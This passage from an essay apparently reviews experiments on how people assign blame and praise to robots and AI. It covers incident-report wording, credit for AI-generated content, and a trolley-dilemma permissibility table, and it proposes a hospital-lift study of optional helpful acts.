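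The researchers suggest that people default to charitable explanations when a story doesn't mention a culpable state of mind. That seems reasonable, but they changed the stories and the question together, so the clearer question may partly explain the reversal. Either way, the wording of a hospital's incident report could affect how much blame its robot gets. "The robot knew a patient was waiting and went first" invites a harsher judgement than "the robot went first", even though both describe the same event.

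People who use AI may get more blame for harmful results than credit for beneficial ones. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* found this pattern among participants in four countries, but they rated credit and blame on different scales, so comparing the two is questionable.

A good deed can inspire people as well as earn their praise. Scheutz and Arnold worried that people might copy a robot that jumps onto the subway track, but experiments by Huang and Chen suggest that robots may inspire people too little. According to ScienceBlog's *Why we need rescue robots to seem brave and vulnerable*, Huang and Chen showed people footage of humans or robots cleaning up after a mudslide, then measured how likely viewers were to take part in a charity clothing drive. Helpful robots inspired people less than human helpers did, and could even discourage them from helping. This fits the idea that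 people admire a rescuer partly for what she risks, though feeling inspired by an act isn't the same as thinking its agent deserves praise.

### Whether the robot had to do it

Researchers don't appear to have asked people directly about supererogatory or suberogatory acts by robots or AI in any experiment from 2025 or 2026. Most earlier experiments can't show how people judge such acts either, because participants rated how wrong an act was or how much blame the agent deserved, usually in scenarios where someone had died.

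Chen and Xie come closest by asking separately what is permissible and what the agent should do. The table combines the answers from all four versions of their story.

| | Should divert the train | Should not |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible to divert it | 626 | 43 |
| Impermissible to divert it | 89 | 244 |

The 626 people in the first cell might think that the agent must divert the train, or that diverting it is merely the better of two permitted options. To tell these views apart, the researchers would also have needed to ask whether *not* diverting the train was permissible.

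Neither DWE nor Knoks and Streit's logic can represent the view of the 89 people who thought that the agent should do something impermissible, because in both systems whatever an agent ought to do is permitted. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic dilemma, the obligation to save lives may override the prohibition on killing without cancelling it. Some participants may also have used "permissible" to mean something like "morally clean".

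The lift would make a better test, because nobody dies and each option can be clearly legitimate. Researchers could describe a porter or a robot carrying the nurse's load, then ask participants whether the agent had to help, how much praise it deserves, and how much blame it would have deserved for not helping. A second story, in which the agent pushes ahead, would test whether people blame a robot for something it was allowed to do. That story would have to state that no hospital rule forbids this, since participants might otherwise assume one does.
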